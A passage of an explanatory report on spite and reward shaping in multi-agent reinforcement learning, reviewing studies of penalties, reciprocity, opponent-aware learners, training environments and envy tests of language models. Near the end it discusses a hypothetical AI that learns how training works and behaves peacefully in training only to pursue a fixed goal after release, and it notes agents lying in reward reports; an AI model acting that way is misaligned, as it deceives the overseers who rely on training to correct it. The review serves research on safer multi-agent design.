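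The designer has to estimate both numbers, and both may change as the agents learn. Even a small error can be serious. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the difference between a fine of 0.62 and one of 0.63 determined whether almost nobody cooperated or most agents did. A spiteful agent could also use its full allowance after every offence, even against an opponent whose behaviour never changes. APC's falling chance of punishment addresses this, because harm that doesn't change behaviour can't be a deterrent. But it also rewards defectors for ignoring punishment, since one that does so for long enough will be left alone.

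**Exempting harm to agents with a bad reputation.** Here the act penalty would apply only when the target is in good standing. The designer needs a rule for assigning reputations, and one candidate is "stern judging", under which an agent's latest action determines its reputation:

| | Partner has a good reputation | Partner has a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | Good | Bad |
| **Defects** | Bad | Good |

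*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) tested stern judging on 500 Q-learners that met in random pairs for one-off prisoner's dilemmas. The agents saw both reputations, but their rewards were not shaped. They learned to cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. Under a rule called shunning, the population collapsed into defection. Cooperation in this setting therefore depended on the exemption for justified harm, because shunning differs from stern judging only in giving a bad reputation to agents that defect against bad partners.

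Stern judging works less well as a licence to harm. It gives a bad reputation to anyone who spares a bad agent, so in the harm game agents would have to destroy points to keep a good reputation. Two agents with bad reputations could restore them by attacking each other. A relative-payoff agent would gain 2 from every attack on a bad target and would have a reason to make innocent agents look guilty. It couldn't do this in Chiva Gil's experiment, because a central system observed every action perfectly and assigned the reputations. He plans to study agents that pass on reputations themselves, through reports that may be wrong or dishonest.

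Penalising agents that give up reward to harm others can weaken deterrence even if the penalty applies only when the agents won't meet again. Harm in a last encounter seems a good sign of spite, because it can't change how the victim treats the attacker later. A selfish agent never gives up reward to do such harm, so the penalty would affect only agents that want to hurt others or take revenge. But the prospect of revenge may be all that keeps a partner honest in the last round. If a thief can gain 2 points in that round, and the victim would give up 1 point to make the thief lose 3, stealing leaves the thief 1 point worse off. Once the penalty restrains the victim, the thief can keep the 2 points.

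The rule also does not penalise spite in games with no known end. In a large population, it would penalise harm that does deter. With 500 agents paired at random, an agent has only a 1 in 499 chance of meeting the same partner in the next round, so nearly every encounter looks like the last. Yet Chiva Gil's agents cooperated because future partners would know what they had done.

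## How the results depend on the opponent

A penalty can stop an agent from attacking, but what the agent then earns depends on its opponent. In the repeated harm game, a relative-payoff agent (w = −1) with an act penalty above 2 learns not to attack any opponent. The table gives the original reward per round once behaviour has settled, with the agent's reward first and the opponent's second.

| Opponent | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
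|---|---|---|
| Always leaves the agent alone | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Always harms the agent | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Reciprocates (tit for tat) | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Selfish learner | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
| Learner with the same shaped reward | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |
| Steers the agent, and harms it if it won't hit back | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |

The opponent gains from the penalty in every row. The agent gains in all but the last, where it loses 2 points per round.

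### Opponents that never change

Against a fixed opponent, each attack the agent gives up leaves it 1 point better off and the opponent 3 points better off, whether the opponent is peaceful or aggressive. An agent that submits to an opponent that always attacks scores 1, while fighting back would leave it with 0, even though submitting makes it look like a victim.

The other reward terms calculated earlier lead to different behaviour. If the agent is penalised by more than 2, but only for mutual harm, it submits to the constant harmer and still attacks the peaceful opponent. The envious agent with α = 5 fights back against the constant harmer and does not attack the peaceful opponent.

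Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested several rewards against fixed opponents. They trained Q-learners for 10,000 rounds in three games and repeated each pairing 100 times. One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while its victim gets 1. Defecting always pays there, so the study measures resistance to temptation and not spite. Its main rewards were:

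- **Selfish:** the agent's own payoff.
- **Utilitarian:** the sum of both payoffs, which is w = 1.
- **Kind:** 5 points for every act of cooperation.
- **Deontological:** a loss of 5 for defecting against an opponent that cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise nothing.

The kind and deontological rewards leave out the game's payoffs. Against an opponent that always defected, the utilitarian and kind agents cooperated anyway. They earned 1 per round and the defector earned 4, whereas each side would have earned 2 if they had defected too. The deontological agent ended up defecting in half of the runs, but only by chance, because its reward after the opponent defects is zero whatever it does.

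### Opponents that reciprocate

Tit for tat starts peacefully and then copies the other player's last action. Each attack on such an opponent gains a relative-payoff agent 2 immediately and loses it 2 in the next round, when the opponent hits back. With an act penalty p, an attack is therefore worth

2 − p − 2γ

and the penalty has to exceed only 2(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 0.2, a tenth of the penalty needed against an opponent that doesn't react.

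This could mislead a designer who adjusts the penalty while training against tit for tat. A penalty of 0.5 would produce lasting peace in training, but if the agent kept learning after deployment, it would learn to attack any partner that doesn't retaliate.

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) extended tit for tat to games with many states. Its agents begin by cooperating, and try to avoid exploitation and return to cooperation afterwards. Each agent switches between a cooperative policy and a defecting one to encourage its opponent to cooperate.

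Training against a good reciprocator doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used, each defection against tit for tat gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 in the next round. With their discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a selfish agent should therefore cooperate, but their selfish learners defected in every run.

### Selfish learners

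In the harm game, a selfish learner is no danger to a peaceful agent, because it loses a point by attacking even if the victim doesn't fight back. Peaceful agents are at more risk in games that reward aggression. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tennant and colleagues found that selfish learners exploited the utilitarian, kind and deontological agents in every run. The exploited agents earned 1 and the selfish learners 4, while two selfish learners playing each other earned 2 each. Against a selfish learner, giving an agent one of these three rewards therefore lowered its own payoff by 1 and raised its opponent's by 2.

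The deontological agent never defected against a selfish learner, but it defected in half of its runs against the fixed defector. Its reward doesn't explain the difference, because both opponents end up defecting in every round.

The other two games were versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Selfish learners exploited the three types of cooperative agent in 56–57% of runs in Chicken and in up to 43% in the Stag Hunt, and most of the remaining runs ended in mutual cooperation. Based on the payoffs alone, exploitation should have been more common in Chicken and rarer in the Stag Hunt, because the best reply to a partner that always cooperates is to defect in Chicken and to cooperate in the Stag Hunt. The selfish learners learned both replies against a fixed cooperator.

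This is probably because a learning partner doesn't cooperate from the start. All the agents began by acting at random, and in both games either action earns an average of 3 against a random partner. Early experience therefore gave the selfish learners no reason to prefer either action, and in about four runs in ten they settled on the worse one. In Chicken this mistake protected the cooperative agents. An opponent that met them after training, when they already cooperated reliably, would probably exploit them more often.

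### Learners with the same reward

Pairs of utilitarian, kind or deontological agents cooperated in every run of all three games, even when the two agents had different rewards. Agents that Tennant and colleagues rewarded for equal payoffs exploited cooperative partners in 15–20% of runs in the prisoner's dilemma. With 50,000 rounds of training instead of 10,000, they learned to cooperate fully with these partners, so the exploitation came from unfinished training and not from the reward.

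Agents that would cooperate with their own type may still avoid one another. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studied partner choice in populations of 16 agents, eight of one type and one of each of eight others. Some types were hostile, including one rewarded for every defection and another whose reward was the negative of the two players' total payoff. In each episode, every agent saw the others' last moves, picked a partner and played one round of a prisoner's dilemma.

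When deontological agents were the majority, they cooperated almost all the time but preferred to play with the two hostile types, which exploited them. They earned less in the game than any other type. Tennant and colleagues call this behaviour apparently self-sabotaging and attribute it to the penalty for defecting against a cooperator, which an agent can never incur if it plays only with defectors.

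The incentive to choose defectors was small. Agents acted at random in 5% of rounds, so a deontological agent defected by accident in about 2.5%. With a penalty of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, it lost an average of 0.125 per round with a cooperative partner and nothing with a defector. The game's payoffs didn't count towards its reward, so nothing offset this loss. Adding the penalty to the original reward would have made a cooperative partner worth about 2.9 per round and a defector at most 1, giving the agents good reason to choose cooperators. The self-sabotage is therefore more an argument against replacing the original reward than against act penalties in general.

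The makeup of the population also affected selfish agents, which mostly defected but cooperated nearly 40% of the time when half the population was rewarded for equal payoffs.

### Negotiators in different pairings

*Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) gives the most complete comparison of training partners with strangers, though it measures bargaining rather than harm. Two agents negotiate which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each agent's favourable clauses total 12 points and its unfavourable ones −12. The agents exchange offers until one repeats the other's offer or they have made 30 offers between them.

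A selfish agent's reward was its own score. A prosocial agent received its own score only if both sides scored above zero and neither could have done better without making the other worse off. It received −0.5 for any other deal. This is an outcome penalty, although Sunder and colleagues call the agents prosocial. Both types received −0.5 if the negotiation failed.

The researchers trained three pairs, which produced four kinds of agent, and tested them over 30,000 negotiations. The table shows each row agent's average score against each column agent, as a share of the 12-point maximum. Bold marks pairs that trained together. The deals with the highest joint score would have given each side an average of 0.70.

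| | Prosocial, trained with prosocial | Prosocial, trained with selfish | Selfish, trained with prosocial | Selfish, trained with selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial, trained with prosocial** | **0.65 and 0.66** | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| **Prosocial, trained with selfish** | 0.68 | not tested | **0.55** | 0.50 |
| **Selfish, trained with prosocial** | 0.71 | **0.73** | not tested | 0.42 |
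| **Selfish, trained with selfish** | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.48 | **0.54 and 0.69** |

Selfish agents outscored prosocial ones in every pairing, but selfishness helped mainly against generous opponents, so a designer shouldn't always prefer a selfish agent. Against the selfish agent that had trained with other selfish agents, the two prosocial agents earned 0.44 and 0.50, while the other selfish agent earned 0.42. The two selfish agents failed to agree in 41% of their negotiations.

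The training partner also affected results, separately from the reward. Of the two prosocial agents, the one trained with a selfish partner did better against all three types of stranger or partner that both faced. When the two met, it earned 0.68 and the other earned 0.51.

Sunder and colleagues had 38 people play three games against each agent. The prosocial agents scored 0.58 and 0.57, and the selfish ones 0.58 and 0.61. The people scored 0.62 and 0.57 against the prosocial agents, but only 0.44 and 0.39 against the selfish ones. Prosocial training therefore lowered the agents' scores by at most 0.04 and raised their human partners' scores by at least 0.13. The people also received a reward for each game in which they outscored the agent, so they had a relative-payoff motive of their own.

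### Agents that steer others' learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, one of the opponent-aware methods mentioned earlier. Suppose that x and y describe the policies of agents 1 and 2, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected returns. A LOLA agent raises

V₁(x, y + Δy), where Δy = η·∂V₂/∂y

Here Δy is the change that the opponent will make if it learns in the ordinary way with step size η. For small steps, this adds a term to agent 1's usual update:

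η · (∂V₁/∂y) · (∂²V₂/∂x∂y)

The first factor after η is the effect of the opponent's policy on agent 1. The second is the effect of agent 1's policy on what the opponent learns.

The harm game shows when steering is possible. Let x and y be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 attack. For selfish agents in a single round, V₂ = 4 − y − 3x. An attack loses agent 2 one point whatever agent 1 does, so the last factor is zero and LOLA behaves like an ordinary learner. An act penalty doesn't change this. But if two relative-payoff agents lose P whenever both attack, then V₂ = 2y − 2x − Pxy, and the extra term is

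η · P · (2 + Px)

This is always positive, so a LOLA agent attacks more than an ordinary learner would, to teach its opponent to submit. A larger P strengthens this incentive to attack. An outcome penalty therefore lets a steering agent bully others in a way that an act penalty does not. When both agents try this, they may crash, as Hutter found in Chicken.

In repeated games, steering an opponent's learning can also lead to cooperation, because an agent that retaliates changes what its opponent learns about attacking. Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player receives −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two ordinary learners mostly learned to defect. Two LOLA agents learned tit for tat and cooperated, although each was trained to maximise only its own return. The basic method requires access to the opponent's policy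 parameters, but a variant estimates them from the opponent's behaviour.

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, use a shaped reward instead. Their agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance of how much an opponent has helped or hurt them, minus how much they have helped or hurt it. At each step, a Reciprocator receives an extra reward of

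balance × effect of its action on the opponent's expected return

The program measures each effect relative to the expected effect of that agent's usual behaviour. Suppose a Reciprocator attacks in half the rounds of the harm game. Compared with its average, an attack lowers the opponent's return by 1.5 and restraint raises it by 1.5. If its balance with the opponent is −1.5, attacking adds 2.25 to its reward and restraint subtracts 2.25. The difference of 4.5 is much larger than the 1 point it loses by attacking. The attack also raises the balance by 1.5 to zero, which removes the incentive for further revenge.

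A Reciprocator's balance acts as a weight on its opponent's payoff. The weight is positive after the opponent helps the Reciprocator and negative after the opponent harms it. By the motivational definition, a Reciprocator is therefore vengeful whenever its balance is negative.

Zhou and colleagues compared Reciprocators with ordinary learners against several opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. M-MAML learns a starting policy that does well once both sides have adapted. MFOS is trained beforehand, over thousands of runs, to influence a learner that starts from scratch. Each table cell gives the learner's average reward, then the opponent's.

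| Opponent | Ordinary learner | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.98, −1.98 | −1.03, −1.06 |
| LOLA | −1.52, −1.30 | −1.05, −1.08 |
| M-MAML | −1.28, −1.25 | −1.05, −1.13 |
| MFOS | −1.88, −0.65 | −1.06, −0.98 |
| Reciprocator | −1.06, −1.03 | −1.06, −1.06 |

MFOS exploited the ordinary learner severely but gained only a slight advantage over the Reciprocator. The ordinary learner did far better with a Reciprocator than with another ordinary learner, so the threat of revenge helped both agents.

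The results were similar in the Coin Game described earlier. Ordinary learners that faced a Reciprocator learned to collect more of their own coins, whereas MFOS held them back by reaching the coins first. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 points each per 32 steps, compared with about 2 in earlier results for LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's policies. Zhou and colleagues didn't run every pairing, because training MFOS against Reciprocators would have taken too much computation.

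Reciprocators have a weakness because they measure harm against the opponent's usual behaviour. If an opponent attacks in every round, after a while each attack counts as having no effect, and the Reciprocator loses its extra reason to retaliate. A milder version occurred in the prisoner's dilemma with sampled play. Once an ordinary learner cooperated predictably, its cooperation stopped counting as help, and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. The learner responded by defecting more, which restored the Reciprocator's reward for cooperating, and the cycle repeated.

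### The exploitation objection

These results bear on a common objection to making agents less spiteful, which is that opponents can threaten an agent they know will avoid mutual harm and take more for themselves. In the last row of the opening table, for example, the unshaped agent attacks whatever its opponent does, so a strategic opponent submits. Once the designer has removed the spite, the opponent attacks and the agent submits.

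Macé and colleagues accept that an aligned AI that seems less spiteful may get worse offers, but they expect the effect to be small. An opponent may not learn that the agent has changed, because it may have no information about what shaped the agent's preferences. It may also have committed itself to a course of action regardless of how spiteful the agent is. They add that reducing spite probably matters most when developers have failed to align an AI with human goals, and they do not count worse deals for a misaligned AI as a backfire. Overall, they judge the intervention moderately more likely to help than to do harm.

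In the earlier example of two firms, losing its spite hurts the spiteful firm only if the selfish rival finds out and adjusts. If the rival does, the firm's profit falls from 17.28 to 16. If the rival doesn't notice and keeps producing 3.6, the firm can produce 4.2 and earn 17.64.

In the harm game, removing spite raises the agent's score by 1 point per round against a fixed opponent, whether peaceful or aggressive, but lowers it by 2 against an opponent that notices the change and exploits it. If the agent meets only these kinds of opponent, removing spite raises its average score as long as fewer than about a third of them are the exploiting kind.

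Experiments support parts of both positions. Shaping can make agents give way to selfish opponents, as Tennant and colleagues' cooperative agents did. Those opponents had no access to the agents' rewards but learned to exploit the agents from play alone, so keeping rewards secret offers little protection over 10,000 rounds. It may offer more in a short encounter.

The negotiation scores are better evidence about opponents that don't react. The agents had stopped learning before they met strangers, so a selfish agent couldn't become tougher when it found that its partner was prosocial. Against these opponents, prosocial agents did about as well as selfish ones or slightly better. This result fits Macé and colleagues' point about commitments, but it can't show how often real opponents would be committed.

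Reciprocators also weaken the objection, because they cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. An agent that retaliates can deter others without a standing wish to harm them. However, Zhou and colleagues started with selfish learners, and nobody in these studies reduced a spiteful agent's spite while preserving its ability to retaliate, then measured how opponents responded.

### From self-play to strangers

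Self-play tests an agent only in the situations its own policy produces. If two agents are peaceful, self-play never tests whether they would survive an attack. Aggressive agents that train together may learn a convention about which of them gives way, and it fails with a partner that expects them to take the other role. The selfish negotiators had this problem. The pair that trained together reached agreement 88% of the time because one of them had learned to concede more. The rate fell to 59% when one of them was paired with a selfish agent that had trained with prosocial partners.

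A high score in self-play can come from a good policy or from a partner that happens to suit it. The second explanation is a particular concern when testing a penalty on spite, because the designer normally gives all the agents in training the same penalty. A high score then shows that the penalised agents do well together, but not how one of them would do against an agent without the penalty.

Melting Pot, a collection of test games that DeepMind researchers released in 2021 and expanded in 2022, separates training partners from test partners. Researchers train their agents in a game however they like, then test them in the same game with a background population of trained agents they have never met. The researchers' agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others, and the score is their average reward.

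The background populations cover many of the opponent types in the opening table. In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, some partners nearly always cooperate, some nearly always defect, and others play tit for tat or punish a defection for the rest of the episode. An agent that has learned to cooperate unconditionally will do well with the cooperators and badly with the defectors.

The standard score would still miss some spite because it leaves out the background agents' rewards. If an agent gave up 1 point to destroy 3 of a background agent's points, its score would fall by only 1 point. If it could do the same damage without giving up any points, its score would not fall at all. A test for spite would have to record both sides' losses and include partners that never retaliate as well as aggressive ones.

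## How the results depend on the training environment

What an agent learns also depends on conditions other than its opponents' policies, such as how much food there is, how large the rewards are and how often it meets the same partner. These conditions change what an agent gains by doing harm, how much a given shaping term achieves, or both.

### Scarcity and crowding

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Gathering, a game in which two agents compete for apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears a fixed time after an agent picks it. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. The hits themselves don't change either agent's reward.

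The researchers trained deep Q-learners for 40 million steps under different environment settings. The agents fired more often when apples took longer to reappear and when victims stayed out of the game longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When apples reappeared faster than one agent could pick them, the agents had no reason to fire.

This aggression benefits the attacker, which gets the apples that its victim would have picked, so it is not yet spite. Leibo and colleagues paired aggressive policies with peaceful ones to estimate the payoffs, and most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas. Patient agents attacked more than impatient ones, because an attacker has to spend time aiming before it gets the extra apples.

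Aggression was lower in the settings with plentiful apples, which come close to the test for spite suggested earlier, removing the competition. But separate agents were trained at each setting, so we can't tell from the reported firing rates whether an agent that had learned to attack under scarcity would stop once apples were plentiful.

A rough calculation shows how scarcity affects the shaping terms. Suppose there are two agents, each can pick at most 0.5 apples per step, aiming takes 5 steps, and a victim is out of the game for 25 steps. Under scarcity, 0.2 apples appear per step and the agents share them equally, so an attacker loses 0.5 apples while aiming and gains 2.5 while the victim is out. When apples are plentiful, each agent always picks 0.5 per step, so an attacker loses 2.5 apples and gains none, while its victim loses 12.5.

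| | Scarce apples | Plentiful apples |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own gain | 2 | −2.5 |
| Victim's loss | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Act penalty that stops a selfish agent | Above 2 | None needed |
| Act penalty that stops a relative-payoff agent | Above 4.5 | Above 10 |
| Added weight that stops a relative-payoff agent | Above 1.8 | Above 0.8 |

Selfish agents have a reason to attack when apples are scarce, but a relative-payoff agent has more to destroy when apples are plentiful. A penalty of 5 would stop the relative-payoff agent only when apples were scarce, while an added weight of 1 would stop it only when they were plentiful.

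Abundant resources don't always prevent conflict. In the common-pool game that Perolat and colleagues studied, agents learned to tag one another first when apples were scarce, then at increasing levels of abundance. This is probably because the apples can run out, so agents still compete for the future supply even when apples are currently plentiful. Tagging also reduced the number of agents harvesting at any time, which lowered the risk of depletion.

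Adding agents can have a similar effect to removing apples. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, groups of two to four selfish agents preserved the apples in a version of Harvest in all five training runs, but performance collapsed in groups of five to seven. Each agent keeps every apple it picks and bears only a share of the later shortage, and that share shrinks as the group grows.

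The weight needed to restore cooperation also varied between games. Converted into an other-payoff weight, the reward sharing needed among seven agents was between about 0.33 and 0.4 in Harvest and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Cleanup. In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward. A weight that works in one environment may therefore not work in another.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied agents that repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource without knowing its capacity. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and a greater variety of AI models made overload worse, while the formation of tribes reduced it. Overload is bad for the agents collectively, but it can happen without any agent giving up reward to hurt another.

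### The scale of the rewards

Multiplying every payoff in the harm game by 10 leaves the game's equilibria the same but raises a relative-payoff agent's gain from an attack from 2 to 20. An act penalty of 3, which was enough to deter the attack before, is now too small. Dividing the original payoffs by 10 makes the same penalty 15 times the minimum needed, and it may then also deter useful punishment.

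A weight on other agents' payoffs doesn't have this problem, because the payoffs it multiplies have also changed in size. The added weight that stops a relative-payoff agent stays at 2/3. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) shows more generally for reward sharing that the share agents must exchange stays the same if every reward is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant.

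Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, tested how the scale of rewards affects incentives for cooperation, though not penalties for harm. One method, MATE, uses tokens of a fixed value x. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators each gain 2x, while a lone cooperator gains x and the defector loses x. With payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for its victim, x must be at least 1 to make cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other player does. If the payoffs grow tenfold, x must be at least 10.

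Their own method, DRIVE, uses differences between rewards instead:

1. An agent whose latest outcome is at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average reward and sends back the result.
3. The sender adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent from its own.

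In the prisoner's dilemma, a regular victim averages −3, so it responds to a defector's 0 with −3. The exchange swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with −3 and the victim with 0, and it would do so at any scale. In the harm game with two relative-payoff agents, it would change a regular attacker's reward from 2 to −2.

The researchers compared the methods in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve, using 20 runs per setting. With constant rewards, MATE and DRIVE both did well. The researchers then changed the rewards in four ways during training:

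- a steady rise to five times the original size
- a decline to about 2% of it
- a rise in steps that began at ten times the original size
- repeated swings that brought the rewards close to zero

Cooperation under MATE fell sharply in every case except Harvest with steadily rising rewards, and was sometimes lower than among agents with no incentives. The first three changes barely affected DRIVE. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever the rewards approached zero, then quickly recovered.

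All the agents trained on returns rescaled to a standard size, but this didn't help MATE because the rescaling also applied to the tokens. A designer could avoid this problem by rescaling the original reward before adding the penalty.

### Temporary altruism

A designer may want agents to be prosocial only while they are learning, so that they settle on a good outcome and then keep to it for selfish reasons. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, tried this in simulated climate negotiations, where each agent represented a region. They used the reward

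rᵢ′ = (1 − α)·rᵢ + α·(average reward of all regions)

When α is close to 1, all the agents pursue nearly the same goal, so they should find an outcome that is good for all of them. The program then gradually lowers α to zero.

The approach can work only if the good outcome is still an equilibrium after the altruism is removed. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters that learn to hunt the stag while prosocial will keep hunting it once they are selfish, because each now expects the other to join it. In the harm game, by contrast, two relative-payoff agents would start attacking again as soon as the added weight fell below 2/3.

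Heitzig and colleagues tried several schedules for α, all with α at zero for the last third of training, and found no significant improvement in the final reward. They suspect that the learning algorithm supplied by the competition's organisers was the cause. Even in a simple game with two regions, it reached a total payoff of about 1.47, roughly halfway between the equilibrium without negotiation (1.442) and the best possible payoff (1.496). The algorithm chose among discrete actions instead of adjusting a continuous one, and each agent treated the others as part of a fixed environment. Because the algorithm may explain the result, it is weak evidence against temporary altruism, and they recommend trying the method again with better algorithms.

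In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, the results depended on the agents' earlier training. Agents that had already learned to be selfish in Harvest collected 295 apples in total when each kept 33% of its own reward, and 540 when each kept 29%. Agents that had only trained alone could learn to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their reward than the level estimated for the selfish agents, though they learned more slowly. A weaker shaping term may therefore be enough if the designer introduces it before the agents learn to exploit one another.

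### Contact and information

How often agents meet the same partner affects whether retaliation can restrain them. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 deep Q-learners on networks where each played the prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours. The agents saw only their opponent's last move and learned from their own rewards. In one type of network, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when the network had more than about a fifth of all possible links.

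Son and colleagues explain that an agent with many neighbours seldom meets opponents with the same strategy several times in a row. This works like a lower γ, because later rewards depend less on how the agent treats its current opponent. They also argue that defection spreads faster when fewer links separate the agents. When they rewired networks without changing the number of links, mutual defection stayed below 60% in networks where agents were more than 3.5 links apart on average, but exceeded 90% in some where the average was below 3. Rewiring also breaks up groups of mutual neighbours, so distance may not be the only cause.

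Deterring spite also takes a larger penalty when an agent has more neighbours. Suppose a relative-payoff agent meets a random neighbour each round, and any victim hits back once at their next meeting. With γ = 0.9, the act penalty must exceed 0.2 if the agent has one neighbour, about 1.05 if it has ten and about 1.55 if it has 31.

In a second experiment, agents chose their partners from the whole population. When agents saw only their opponent's last move, telling them who the opponent was reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%. When they saw its last five or ten moves, cooperation rose above 50% and knowing the opponent's identity no longer made a significant difference. Son and colleagues explain that a defector only has to learn to exploit one chosen victim, while a cooperator attracts many defectors and has to learn to retaliate against each. The spiteful agents on changing networks,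 described earlier, had a similar advantage because they sought out peaceful partners.

The shaping terms themselves require different information:

| Term or method | What the program must observe |
|---|---|
| Act penalty | Who took the harmful action |
| Outcome penalty | The joint result |
| Other-payoff weight, target angle or inequity aversion | Other agents' rewards |
| DRIVE | Rewards that neighbours report |

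A designer who runs the training can usually observe all of this, but agents that keep learning after deployment may have to rely on one another's reports. Under DRIVE, an attacker can avoid its penalty by not sending its reward. A neighbour can also lie in its reply. If the neighbour understates its average by 5 points and its reply is the lowest, the sender's shaped reward falls by 5 points and the neighbour's rises by 5. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation.

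Macé and colleagues also expect agents to be more likely to learn tendencies that depend on others' preferences, such as spite, when they can observe those preferences more directly. A designer who uses an other-payoff weight can reduce this risk by calculating the shaped reward without showing the agent the other agents' rewards.

### Whether the change lasts

An agent that stops learning before the designer removes a penalty keeps the same policy. A relative-payoff agent that keeps learning will eventually try an attack, receive 2 more than it would for peace and start attacking again. A new setting can also expose behaviour not tested in training, because the agent may meet new opponents or reach outcomes it never visited.

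Agents can carry aggression into new settings even when they weren't rewarded for it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes test opponents for a game about claiming territory. These agents received no special reward, but they trained alongside others that were rewarded for extreme aggression, and they became fairly aggressive too. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes an opponent, trained in the same way, that often attacks other players and tries to take their resources. Attacks can earn reward in these games, so this isn't clear evidence of spite, but it does suggest that penalising one agent may not be enough if its training partners remain aggressive.

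Macé and colleagues are concerned with lasting goals, which are deeper than habits. They ask whether efforts to prevent spite would still help if developers failed to give an AI the goals they intended. The answer depends on how much the order of training matters.

If the order of training matters a great deal, a penalty can come too late. Once the system's early tendencies have settled into a goal and it has learned how training works, it does whatever earns a high reward so that it can pursue that goal after release. A penalty added then would make the system behave peacefully in training without changing its goal.

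If the order of training matters little, an early penalty that the designer later withdrew would have no lasting effect on the agents' goal, although it could still help them reach a better equilibrium. A reward that doesn't favour harm could prevent spite even if it were wrong in other ways. But for this to work, the network's built-in biases must not favour systems that only pretend to share the training goal, and the goal must carry over to new situations as intended.

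Macé and colleagues don't claim to know which account is right. They would stop trying to shape goals early in training if, for example, systems that tended to harm others early on never came to value harm for its own sake. The climate experiment can't settle the question because it measured final rewards, not what the agents valued.

### Changing the tasks instead of the reward

Penalties counteract incentives for spite that the designer may be able to remove from the training environment. Macé and colleagues propose replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills without favouring spite. They make an exception for safety methods that depend on competition, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. They also suggest removing games like Chicken and the two-firm example, where a reputation for spite makes rivals back down. Developers would have to show that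 such changes don't make their systems much less capable.

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations, a small share of competitive games was enough to produce spite, so removing most of these games from the training environment may not prevent it.

Macé and colleagues also recommend selecting agents by absolute rather than relative performance. In the harm game, such selection can still favour harmers if a small pool of agents play only one another, as shown earlier. If each agent instead plays the same fixed set of partners, and the partners don't react, a peaceful agent always scores 1 point more than a harmer.

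An agent that never encounters aggression in training may not learn to defend itself. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, a population that divides resources fairly in the Melting Pot territory game does much better against an aggressive visitor if it can still defend itself than if it has forgotten how. A designer could therefore keep some aggressive opponents in training, while making sure that agents gain nothing by attacking first.

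Changing the tasks can also prevent self-destructive behaviour unrelated to spite. In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points shared among all the agents. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Selfish agents earn more in the long run by eating green mushrooms, because the others later eat the extra green ones and share the points. Five agents that trained together from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, because the benefit of eating green ones came too late for them to learn the connection. Willis and colleagues instead began with one agent, which had an immediate reason to prefer green mushrooms because it received all 2 points from each. When they added the others gradually, the agents learned to eat more green mushrooms and earned more points, with no change to the reward function.

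## Spite and reward training in language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far learned one game from scratch. A language model starts a game with tendencies from earlier training, first on huge amounts of human writing and then on tasks that reward helpful answers. Researchers have tested whether such models give up points to hurt others, and some have used reward training to change how a model plays.

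### Giving up points to lower a rival's score

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, looked for envy in eight models: GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok-3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen-3. In their point-allocation game, a model picks one of four options that add or remove points for itself and for another model. They used three payoff tables, including this one:

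| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Own lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 |

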